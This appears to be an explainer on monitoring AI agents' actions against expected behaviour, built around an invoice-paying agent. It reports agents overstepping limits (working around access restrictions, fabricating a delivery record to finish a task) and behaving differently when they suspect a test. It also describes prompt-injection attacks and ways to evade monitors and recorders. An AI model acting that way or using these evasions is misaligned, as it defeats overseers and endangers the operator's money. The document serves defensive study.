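# Conformance monitoring of AI agents: checking what agents do against what is expected of them

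## What conformance monitoring is

Conformance monitoring compares what an AI agent does in real use with a description of what its operator expects, and raises an alarm when the two differ. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, a database or a payment system. Because the agent acts through these tools, its mistakes can take effect at once. For example, a wrong payment can leave the account before anyone checks it, unlike a wrong answer in a chat window, which the reader may catch before acting on it.

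A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the last step. A run's *trace*, also called a transcript or a trajectory, is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The *baseline* is a description of expected behaviour, which people can write as rules or a program can learn from past runs. A *deviation* is any difference between the observed behaviour and the baseline, harmful or not, and *drift* is a gradual change in behaviour over a long run or over many runs. The *monitor* reads traces, compares them with the baseline and raises alarms. It can be a program, another language model or a person.

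A trace can be misleading about the result of a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A monitor that reads only the agent's messages would miss the failure.

### An agent that pays invoices

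Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. In a normal run, the agent reads the invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account. It then matches these with the purchase order and the delivery record, approves the invoice if the amount is within its limit, and sends the payment.

The agent handles 10,000 invoices a day, one per run. It refers about 1,000 of them (10%) to a person because the amount is too high or the documents don't match. Ten of the 10,000 runs are bad, meaning the company would have stopped them had it known all the facts, but nobody at the company knows which ten.

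Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and normally refers 10% of them to people for checking. If that share fell to 2% over some months, any single run might still look fine, but the agent would be paying 800 invoices a day that people would previously have checked.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

The company will have tested the agent before giving it access to a bank account. One problem with relying on that test is that an agent may handle the same task differently each time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Rare failures are harder to catch. If the invoice agent mishandles one invoice in a thousand, at random, a test on 500 invoices has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of showing no failures. An agent that passed this test would still mishandle about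 ten invoices a day once in use.

That calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) argue in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that checking software during operation outperforms classical testing when the software's behaviour depends heavily on an environment that nobody can describe precisely. An invoice agent's environment includes every supplier, every supplier's accounting software and anyone who can email the agent.

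The agent can also change, because its behaviour depends on both the model and the software that passes it instructions and tools. Updating the model or rewording an instruction in effect produces a different agent, which the earlier tests did not cover. A mathematical proof of good behaviour would avoid the sampling problem, but Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers such proofs impractical before deployment because language models' output is random, their reasoning is opaque and they are continually updated.

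Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Upstox reported Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, became somewhat more compliant with safety expectations when it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic did not think this hid important problems, partly because it had also observed the model in pilot deployments. Its reliance on those observations supports the case for monitoring models in use.

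Tests remain useful after release. A team can continuously rerun a fixed set of tasks to catch drift. A rerun would probably reveal that a model update had made the agent worse at matching, but it wouldn't detect a new kind of forged invoice, because the test invoices stay the same.

### Four questions about a run

Discussions of monitoring often conflate four questions: whether a behaviour is unusual, whether it is forbidden, whether it is harmful, and who or what caused it. A run is unusual if it differs from past runs, forbidden if it breaks the rules, and harmful if it has bad effects on the company or on others. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others, as the invoice agent example shows.

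| What happens | Unusual? | Forbidden? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the yearly insurance premium, the largest payment of the year, with all papers in order. | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster tricks an employee into changing a supplier's account number in the company's files, then sends a copy of a genuine invoice that is due. The agent reads, matches, approves and pays. | No | No | Yes |
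| The warehouse records deliveries late, so the agent routinely pays one supplier before the delivery record exists. The goods always arrive. | No | Yes | No |
| The agent has skipped the check for duplicates for months and pays some invoices twice. | No | Yes | Yes |
| For the first time, the agent splits an €18,000 invoice into two payments of €9,000 to stay under its €10,000 limit. The company owes the money. | Yes | Yes | No |
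| The agent pays 2,000 invoices weeks early on one day, each within the rules, and the company cannot pay its staff. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent takes an account number from an email instead of the supplier file and pays a thief. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A baseline learned from past runs helps identify unusual behavior. It would flag the insurance premium, even though that payment is fine, and miss the skipped duplicate check, which has gone on long enough to look normal. Written rules would catch the skipped check and allow the premium, but they would miss the 2,000 early payments unless somebody had thought to limit the daily total. Neither method catches the fraudulent invoice, because its trace may match that of a good run in every respect. To discover the harm, the company needs information from outside the trace, such as from a phone call to the supplier.

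The table has no column for the cause because the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose payments to new bank accounts double in a week. The alarm would look the same whether a large supplier had moved its accounts to another bank, an attacker was sending false changes of address, or the agent had begun to guess at account numbers it cannot read.

### Three causes of deviation

*Benign drift* is gradual change with an acceptable cause, such as a new mix of tasks or an approved update. If the company buys a business in Poland, the invoice agent will look up exchange rates far more often. The right response is to revise the baseline.

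*Manipulation* is when an outsider deliberately steers the agent. An attacker might hide white text on the white background of an invoice, telling the agent to send the payment to a different account. The company would then want to block the sender and search earlier runs for the same trick.

*Emergent failure* is misbehaviour that nobody intended or specified and that arises without an attacker. For example, the delivery database might stop responding, and the agent might write the missing delivery record itself and match the invoice against it to finish its task. In this case, the remedy is to change the agent's instructions or permissions.

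Emergent failures of roughly this kind do occur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company also noted a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, the same pattern as in the example of the invented delivery record.

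Separating the causes is hard because agents are meant to adapt. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) present *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents, which was developed largely at the bank Barclays. They observe that most adaptations are benign improvements, but that the same mechanisms can signal an attack or a misaligned agent. One of their examples is a profit-seeking trading agent whose strategies become slightly more aggressive over time, a dangerous trend even though each trade looks legitimate.

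### How to describe a monitor's performance

Judging a monitor involves four quantities. The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad runs that trigger an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good runs that trigger an alarm. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are raised on bad runs. The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are bad, which for the invoice agent is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

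The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, but a low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision. With so few bad runs, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones. Published figures need careful reading for the same reason. Wang and colleagues report a "false positive rate" that they calculate by dividing false positives by the number of detections. The result is close to one minus precision, the share of alarms that are wrong, and is a poor guide to how often good runs trigger alarms.

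Base rates in practice may be lower than in the invoice example. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and one run can contain many, so the share of affected runs could be higher.

### Where the idea comes from

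Conformance monitoring draws on three older fields. The name comes from the study of business processes, where conformance checking compares an office system's event log with a model of how the work should be done. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst use the example of an insurer that must consult an expert on every high-value claim. In one of their example logs, 51 of the 252 high-value claims are completed without consulting the expert. To measure such mismatches, they define fitness as the degree to which the model can reproduce the logged sequences, and calculate it by replaying the log through the model step by step.

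Their paper also gives two warnings that apply to agents. High fitness alone proves little, because a model that permits any step in any order fits every log perfectly. A mismatch may also be no one's fault, because some models only describe how work usually goes. Hospital staff, for instance, must be free to depart from the normal course in an emergency.

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that took shape around a workshop founded in 2001, provides a precise definition of a monitor. Leucker and Schallhart define it as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The verdict should have at least three possible values, because an unfinished run often leaves the question open. Suppose an agent must not pay an invoice before it is approved. If the agent pays without approval, it has broken the rule, whatever happens next. Once the invoice is approved, paying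 it can no longer break the rule. Before either event, the verdict should be "inconclusive". Engineers usually write such rules in a formal language, often a temporal logic, and generate the monitor from them automatically. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues note that the method gives very precise information about the execution it observes, but has limited coverage of all possible executions.

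The idea of learning a baseline of normal behavior came from intrusion detection. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed a general model in which a system keeps a historical profile of each user, compares new activity with it and reports anomalies, so it needs no list of known attacks. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied the idea to programs instead of users. The researchers recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the mail program sendmail made while handling 112 test messages, and stored the short sequences that occurred. Whole runs seldom repeated exactly, but the local order of calls was stable, and after about 3,000 calls almost no new patterns appeared. When the researchers ran four known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the sequences of eleven calls were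 new.

That experiment used only artificial mail. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, later collected normal behaviour from live use as well. But the method would probably still miss an intruder who used another person's account, since the programs would behave as usual. Forrest and colleagues had acknowledged this more basic limit from the start. The fraudulent invoice poses the same problem in an accounts department.

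Forrest and colleagues expected their method to work for many programs because the code of most programs is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent has no such code to constrain its steps. The model chooses each tool call based on everything it has read so far, and it can complete the same task correctly in many ways. The invoice agent may find a purchase order by its number, search for it by supplier and amount, or ask the buyer, and it may check the bank account early or late. Even with a fixed set of steps, the number of possible orders grows quickly. Rozinat and van der Aalst point out that eight steps that do not depend on each other can occur in 8! = 40,320 orders.

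A baseline that lists the permitted sequences of actions will raise alarms on good work that follows a different sequence. Anthropic warns that checks for an expected pattern can fail valid variations, and describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, but got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Whether that run conformed depends on whose expectations count, since the airline might well have wanted the use of the loophole flagged.

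If the baseline is loosened until every good route fits, it becomes the model that permits everything again. For the invoice agent, a more promising approach is to let the route vary and require what all correct routes share: approval comes before payment, the account number comes from the supplier file, and no invoice leads to more than one payment. The fraudulent invoice in the table would still satisfy all three conditions.

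## Recording what the agent does

A monitor can check only what the trace contains, so its builder has to choose where to record the agent, what to record, and how to protect the trace from later changes.

### Where to record

An agent's *framework* is the software that carries messages between the model and its tools. Code added to the framework can record the instructions, the model's messages, and each tool call with its result. Wang and colleagues note that LangChain and CrewAI, which can call outside code during a run, allow internal steps such as plans to be recorded, while thin wrappers around a model provider's interface mostly expose only actions.

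The main gap in a trace is the activity that a tool call sets off. If the agent runs a script, the trace may show a successful "execute script" call but not the files the script changed. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), a trace may omit operations by scripts generated during the run, native binaries, and child processes without recording code. An agent that can edit files on its machine may also be able to edit a log kept there.

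A *gateway* is a separate program that every tool call has to pass through. For the invoice agent, it could be the server that holds the bank credentials and sends payments on the agent's behalf. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent's machine holds no keys and a separate system logs every decision about a tool call. A gateway can capture the arguments of each call, and the agent cannot alter the gateway's log. But it does not capture the agent's plans or anything the agent does by another route. For example, if the agent found a bank password in a shared folder, it could use it to pay an invoice without the gateway recording the payment.

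Recording on the machine itself closes some of these gaps. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model where the encryption library handles them in plain text, and it records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It links each action to a model response using three clues: whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action follows the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the two share text such as a filename. On three coding tasks, recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

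A recorder that follows only the processes descended from an agent can miss some that the agent caused. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a malicious entry in the machine's task scheduler, which the scheduler runs long after the agent has exited. The new process descends from the scheduler, so the recorder misses it. *AgentLoupe* instead links a process to the agent when the process touches a resource that the agent has touched. Machine-level recording also shows little of what happens on other people's servers, such as what a bank does with a payment order.

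The invoice agent works almost entirely through remote services, so a gateway in front of the bank and recording code in the framework would record most of the actions that matter. An agent that writes and runs its own programs needs machine-level recording as well.

### Which events to record

Wang and colleagues sort events into three types. *Action* events, such as tool calls and requests for permission, affect or query the outside world. *Coordination* events, such as messages, the creation of sub-agents and referrals to a human, take place between agents or between an agent and a person. *Internal* events, which they call cognitive, include starting a plan, setting a goal and reading from memory.

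Most rules about payments can be checked with action events alone. Coordination events are needed to track the share of invoices that the agent refers to people, because a company that doesn't record referrals will not notice that share falling from 10% to 2%. Internal events could give earlier warning, since they may reveal a changed goal before the first wrong payment.

It is unclear how much recording internal events helps. In a test on 1,033 scenarios, Wang and colleagues' system detected 99.8% of violations, while a commercial tracing tool that received only model and tool events detected 68.5%. But a language model wrote the traces in the system's own event format, and the scenarios targeted the kinds of violation the system was built to find. A recorded plan is also only text the model produced, and the agent may not follow it. It is safer to base firm rules on actions and use plans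 as supporting evidence.

### One invoice run as a log

Suppose the agent receives an invoice for €14,200, above its €10,000 limit. The log of the run might look like this:

| Step | Time | Actor | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Agent | read_invoice | INV-4471, €14,200, account ending 3301. Source: email attachment |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Agent | look_up_supplier | Account ending 3301. Source: supplier file |
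| 3 | 09:14:08 | Agent | match_documents | Purchase order and delivery record agree with the invoice |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | Agent | refer_to_person | Amount exceeds limit |
| 5 | 11:32:40 | M. Lind | approve | Approval A-562: INV-4471, €14,200, account ending 3301 |
| 6 | 11:32:44 | Agent | send_payment | €14,200 to account ending 3301. Source of account: step 2. Approval: A-562 |

Without the approver's name, step 5 shows only that an approval exists. The company can no longer check whether a person gave it, whether that person had authority to approve €14,200, or whether the buyer approved their own purchase.

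It also matters which system recorded the approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent emails a document after a user confirms in a chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no approval covering that email, so the email breaks the firm's policy. For the invoice agent, the record of approval should likewise come from the system where people approve payments, and should include the amount and the account.

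Without timestamps, the company could still tell from the step numbers that approval came before payment. But it could not enforce a rule that approvals expire after 24 hours. It also could not total each day's payments, which is how it would catch 2,000 invoices paid weeks early.

If the record doesn't show where the agent got the account number, a monitor can't check for the most obvious fraud. Step 6 would look the same whether the agent had taken the number from the supplier file or from the email. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two example runs that both read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run the lookup returned the payee's account number, while in the attacked run the number appeared only in an email.

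The recorder also has to identify reliably where information came from. Kekatos and colleagues first treated a payee as known if its account number had appeared earlier in text formatted like an account record. An attacker who planted one such line could have prevented the alarm in 94% of the 403 banking runs that the check flagged. This attack never worked when they accepted only numbers returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, although an attacker who controlled the database could still succeed.

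### Twelve fields, and what public benchmarks record

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. Four describe the tool called, the action, the recipient and the object acted on. Three identify who acted, when, and in which session. Two give the state before and after the event, and the last three give the source, the identifier of any approval, and a "trust domain". The invoice log above has no session, states or trust domain. Recording the states would show an invoice changing from "unpaid" to "paid", and would reveal a second payment because it would start from "paid". The trust domain could show whether information came from the company's own systems or from somewhere outsiders can write.

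The researchers then measured how often three public collections of agent runs contain the information that such checks need. AgentDojo tests attacks hidden in text that agents read, STAC contains chains of innocent-looking calls that end in harm, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Information recorded | AgentDojo (6,899 runs) | STAC (483) | R-Judge (571) |
|---|---|---|---|
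| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |

These collections measure attacks and agent behaviour, so the gaps are not flaws. But nobody can use them to test how well a monitor checks approvals or deadlines, so a good score on AgentDojo is weak evidence about a monitor that relies on either.

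Adding a column would not be enough, because AgentDojo's users send one message at the start of a run and have no later turn in which to approve anything. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, has a policy that requires the agent to ask before changing anything, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the user had given permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. If a company's process, like AgentDojo, has no step where a person gives approval, the approval field will stay empty however good the logging is.

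### Translating calls into events

Rules refer to types of event, such as "payment" or "approval", while traces contain tool names such as `send_money`. A program has to translate the tool names into event types, which Kekatos and colleagues did by looking for keywords in the names. One STAC run consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The translation drops the first two, which only read data, and turns the other two into an approval followed by a destructive action. A rule against unapproved deletion then raises no alarm, although the name `confirm_for_deletion` does not establish that a person confirmed anything.

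Keywords also match by accident. The keyword `ack`, meant to catch acknowledgements, also occurs in `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. The program counted 595 such calls as approvals, and each one suppressed every later rule in its run. The keyword `transaction` caused the opposite error because it made the program count lookups of past transactions as payments. With the same rules and traces, correcting the matching errors raised measured detection of successful AgentDojo attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

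Even after the corrections, the keywords gave the right type for only 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools. Using the hand labels instead raised detection further, to 79.9%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 43.9%, because the hand labels marked more tools as risky. Published detection rates can therefore depend heavily on a translation step that readers rarely see.

The corrected keywords would still misclassify plausible invoice tools, counting `confirm_delivery` as an approval and `check_payment_status` as a payment. A company whose agent has a dozen tools can avoid most of these errors by assigning each tool a type by hand and raising an alarm whenever a tool without a type appears. General-purpose tools need more care, because a database query can read or delete records depending on its arguments.

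### Protecting the record

The usual protection against tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. In *aiAuthZ*, each log entry contains a sequence number, its own hash and the previous entry's hash, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite all of it and compute new hashes. To make this detectable, the operator has to store the latest hash somewhere that person cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the operator's own organisation still requires outsiders to trust that organisation.

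A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. Zhao therefore treats completeness separately from integrity, and proposes comparing the log in both directions with a record that the agent does not write. For payments, the bank statement is such a record. If the statement shows 9,950 payments on a day when the log shows 9,948, at least two are missing from the log. A payment that appears only in the log either failed or never happened. The comparison also helps to interpret an empty dashboard, which can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

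### The state of standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. It records each operation as a *span*. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and for the agent's identifier and version. Recording the version helps distinguish an approved update from an unexplained change in behaviour.

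By default, though, the conventions leave out the details an invoice monitor most needs. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool call's arguments and results are recorded only if the operator turns that on, so a default trace would show that the agent called `send_payment` but not how much it paid or to whom. The tool-call span also has no dedicated field for an approval or for the source of an argument, so a company would have to add its own. The conventions are still changing. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of August 21, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

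*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an event format specifically for monitoring agents' behaviour. Every event must include an agent identifier, a timestamp, a sequence number, the previous event's hash and a signature. AEBA also requires a signed event whenever someone changes the agent's code or model, so a sudden shift in behaviour without such an event is suspicious. Its sample payment event includes the payee, the amount and the outcome, but no approver or source for the payee's account. The format has no category for plans or memory reads, so these would have to go under "custom".

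AEBA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, submitted it independently. The IETF has not adopted it, and the current version expires on February 27, 2027. A different draft, AIMS, belongs to an IETF working group. Zhao points out that AIMS's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A company could follow either AIMS's minimum or OpenTelemetry's defaults and still be unable to check where its money went.

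### The cost of full traces

The invoice agent's traces take up a manageable amount of storage. If a trace averages 200 kilobytes of text, 10,000 runs a day produce 2 gigabytes, or about 730 gigabytes a year. Machine-level recording produces many more entries. Zheng and colleagues recorded a short attack that generated 521 events, which their tool merged into 37. At 500 events per run, the invoice agent would generate 5 million events a day.

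Privacy is a harder problem, because full traces contain bank details, names and whatever else suppliers put in their emails, and collecting them in one place creates a new target for thieves. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing messages by default because of their sensitivity and size. For production systems where either is a concern, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace.

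Sharif suggests replacing personal data with hashes where a monitor only needs to know whether two values match. For example, a hash would be enough to check that the account paid is the one in the supplier file. The hash should use a secret key, because otherwise someone could hash every possible account number and look for a match. But a judge model (a language model that reads the trace and decides whether it conforms) can't recognise a suspicious instruction in an email if the text has been hashed.

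Deleting old text can conflict with protecting the log, and Sharif accepts that erasure may partly break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each entry's hash from a digest of the content instead of from the encrypted content. The company can then erase the content and still verify the chain.

A reasonable compromise for the invoice agent is to keep the structured fields of every run for years and the full text for a few months, with access limited to investigators. This makes problems that are discovered late harder to investigate. If an auditor finds after a year that the agent has been paying some invoices twice, the fields will show which ones, but the emails and messages that might explain why will be gone.

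## Writing the expected behaviour down

A log of the invoice agent's work becomes useful for monitoring once the company has a baseline to compare it with. A company that writes its own baseline has to decide how much of the agent's behaviour to specify. A process model specifies every step and the order of the steps. A state machine or a temporal-logic rule specifies only the events that matter to one requirement. A policy in plain language specifies the least, because someone still has to work out what each sentence requires in a particular run.

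### A process model with token replay

Suppose the company's model of a payment has four steps in a fixed order: match the documents, get approval, pay, and send the supplier a payment notice. Process analysts often draw such a model as a *Petri net*, in which tokens mark how far a run has progressed. A run starts with one token. Each step consumes the token left by the previous step and produces one for the next, and the end of the run consumes the last token.

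*Token replay* moves the tokens through the model according to the steps in the log. If a logged step needs a token that isn't there, the program adds one so that the replay can continue, and counts it as missing. Tokens left over at the end count as remaining. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026), which applies the method to hospital records, gives the formula for fitness:

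fitness = ½ (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining/produced)

For the invoice agent, four runs would score as follows:

| Run | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Remaining | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps in order | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Skips approval | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Skips the payment notice | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pays twice | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

When the agent skips approval, the payment step lacks its token, so the program adds one. The token that the matching step left for approval remains unused. Each half of the formula then gives ½ × (1 − ¼), for a total of 0.75. Skipping the payment notice does little harm but gets the same score, and paying twice gets a higher score than either.

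Fitness therefore measures how much of a run matches the model, but not how serious the mismatch is. It also becomes less sensitive to a single skipped step as processes get longer. Skipping one step out of *n* gives a fitness of 1 − 1/*n*, so a 20-step process without approval would score 0.95. If ten of the day's 10,000 runs skipped approval and the rest were perfect, the whole day's log would have a fitness of 0.9998.

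The position of the missing token is more useful than the fitness score. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that analysts read missing and remaining tokens as local violations that show which required activity the run skipped. The company could raise an alarm whenever a token is missing at the payment step, regardless of the run's fitness.

Another option is to give each requirement a weight. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines a compliance score as one minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. If approval had a weight of 6, matching 3 and the notice 1, a run missing only approval would score 0.4 and a run missing only the notice would score 0.9. The company would have to choose these weights itself, and they strongly affect the score. The score can also hide a serious violation among many minor rules that the agent followed, so violating a rule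 as important as approval should trigger an alarm by itself.

A bigger problem with process models is that agents vary the steps they take. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker with eight rules about things such as order, amounts and identity. The checker missed every case where the agent called the wrong tool, because no rule required a particular sequence of tools. The researchers later added a required sequence, which caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the eight rules had passed.

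### A state machine for each invoice

A *state machine* tracks one requirement. It is always in one of a few states, and only events that affect the requirement move it to another. For example, how the agent looks up a purchase order doesn't change the state of a machine that tracks approvals.

The MI9 framework of Wang and colleagues compiles its rules into state machines. In their bank transfer example, the machine starts idle and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer. Otherwise it can report a violation to the part of MI9 that pauses or restricts agents.

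In this rule, the approval comes after the transfer request. That works if the system holds the money while it waits, but if the tool pays immediately, the alarm comes a minute after the money has gone. The rule would also wrongly flag the €14,200 invoice in the example log, which a person approved four seconds before the payment. The machine would not count that approval. It would start waiting for one when the agent paid, and report a violation 60 seconds later.

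A machine that fits the company's process could look like this:

| Current state | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Authorised approval of this invoice | Approved |
| Unapproved | Payment | Violation |
| Approved | Payment of the approved amount to the approved account | Paid |
| Approved | Any other payment | Violation |
| Approved | 24 hours pass without payment | Unapproved |
| Paid | Another payment | Violation |

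The company needs one such machine per invoice. MI9 keeps one for each agent, which would be too coarse here because approving one invoice could allow the payment of another. To catch duplicate payments, the machine must also persist after the run ends, since the agent may pay the same invoice again in a new run a week later.

State machines take little compute to run and are easy to inspect. MI9's patterns typically have fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them. Wang and colleagues state that events arriving too late for the system to put them in order can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That seems too strong for a rule with a deadline. If a manager approved before the deadline but the record of the approval arrived after it, the machine would already have reported a violation.

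### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic can express the same kinds of requirement as formulas, without listing the states. Kekatos and colleagues use *metric first-order temporal logic*, which can refer to particular objects ("first-order") and to elapsed time ("metric"). One of their rules is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "always", ∀a means "for every a", the arrow means "if … then", and the filled diamond means "at some point in the past". The whole formula means that every destructive action on a came after an approval of a.

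How much this requires depends on what *a* stands for. In the researchers' general tests it stood only for the run, so any earlier approval in the same run would satisfy the rule. An agent with approval to delete one file could then delete another. For the invoice agent, the company should bind the approval to the invoice *i*, the amount *m* and the payee's account *p*, and give it a time limit:

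□ ∀i,m,p. (pay(i,m,p) → ◆[0,24h] approved(i,m,p))

Under this rule, every payment needs an approval of the same invoice, amount and account within the previous 24 hours. The €14,200 payment passes, but it would fail if the agent paid €14,300, used another account, or waited until the next afternoon.

The program MonPoly can check such formulas against a log. In one test, Kekatos and colleagues gave it a rule that consent to export data expires after 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. It also enforced a limit on how often an agent could operate a device within six hours. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, so the tests show that the language can express timed rules but don't show that the rules catch real misconduct.

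Rules about the future are harder to check during a run. A monitor can't tell that an agent has broken the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a notice to the supplier" until the run ends, because the agent might still send the notice. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only on the completed trace. Adding a deadline, as MI9 does with its 60-second limit, lets the monitor detect a violation sooner.

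If a monitor can tell during a run that an action breaks a rule, it can also block the action before it takes effect. Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let a call through if the agent repeated it with the same arguments. Compliance improved for five of seven models. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst of the three they tried for four of the seven models, because the agent had no chance to recover. For payments, the company could explain the refusal to the agent but keep refusing the payment until it is approved.

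### How five general rules performed on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five reusable rules, each requiring prior approval for one class of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They tested the rules on recorded runs, without running any agent.

The AgentDojo runs came from OpenAI's GPT-4o with no defence. In 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, the agent did what the attacker wanted. At least one rule fired on 1,354 of those 1,931 runs (70.1%), but also on 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

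The AgentDojo average hides large differences between its four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Banking is closest to the invoice agent's work. Almost every attack there triggers a rule, but so does most legitimate work, because both involve sending money. If the invoice agent's legitimate work triggered the rules at the same rate, it would cause about 7,900 false alarms a day. That figure is rough, since the banking tasks include only 24 legitimate runs, but the rules would clearly be unusable for that agent. In travel, few tasks or attacks involve moving money or sending data, so the rules rarely fire on either.

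Across 22 models without defences, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of legitimate runs, depending on the model.

#### How early the rules fire

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7%, rules fired only at the harmful call, and in 29.9% no rule fired. On STAC, rules gave an earlier warning in 11.8% of chains and fired only at the last step in 61.5%.

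A rule that fires at the harmful call can still stop it if the monitor sits in a gateway that checks each call before passing it on. The 52.4% may also overstate how often the rules detected an attack in progress. In an attacked run, the agent often works on the user's own task as well, and the rules fire on many legitimate tasks. Some early alarms could have come from an ordinary payment or email before the attack.

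#### Why the rules fire so often

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the traces rather than the logic. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so each rule in effect checks only whether a risky type of action occurred, and a simple list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. STAC's users sometimes give permission, but the researchers found an approval before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains.

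The diagnosis explains the banking figures well, but the researchers could not test the rules on better traces because τ-bench, where users do confirm changes, has no labelled attacks. Attackers might still get approvals by deceiving the person who gives them, as with the fraudulent invoice.

Better traces would not prevent every miss either. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, compared with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which leaves no distinctive pattern of actions.

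#### What rules about specific objects gain

The researchers compared the general payment rule with a more specific check for known payees, which flags a payment only if the payee's account has not appeared earlier in the run's account data. They also tested a similar rule for emails to people outside the user's contacts.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
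| Any unapproved payment (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown account (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any unapproved sending of data (workspace) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
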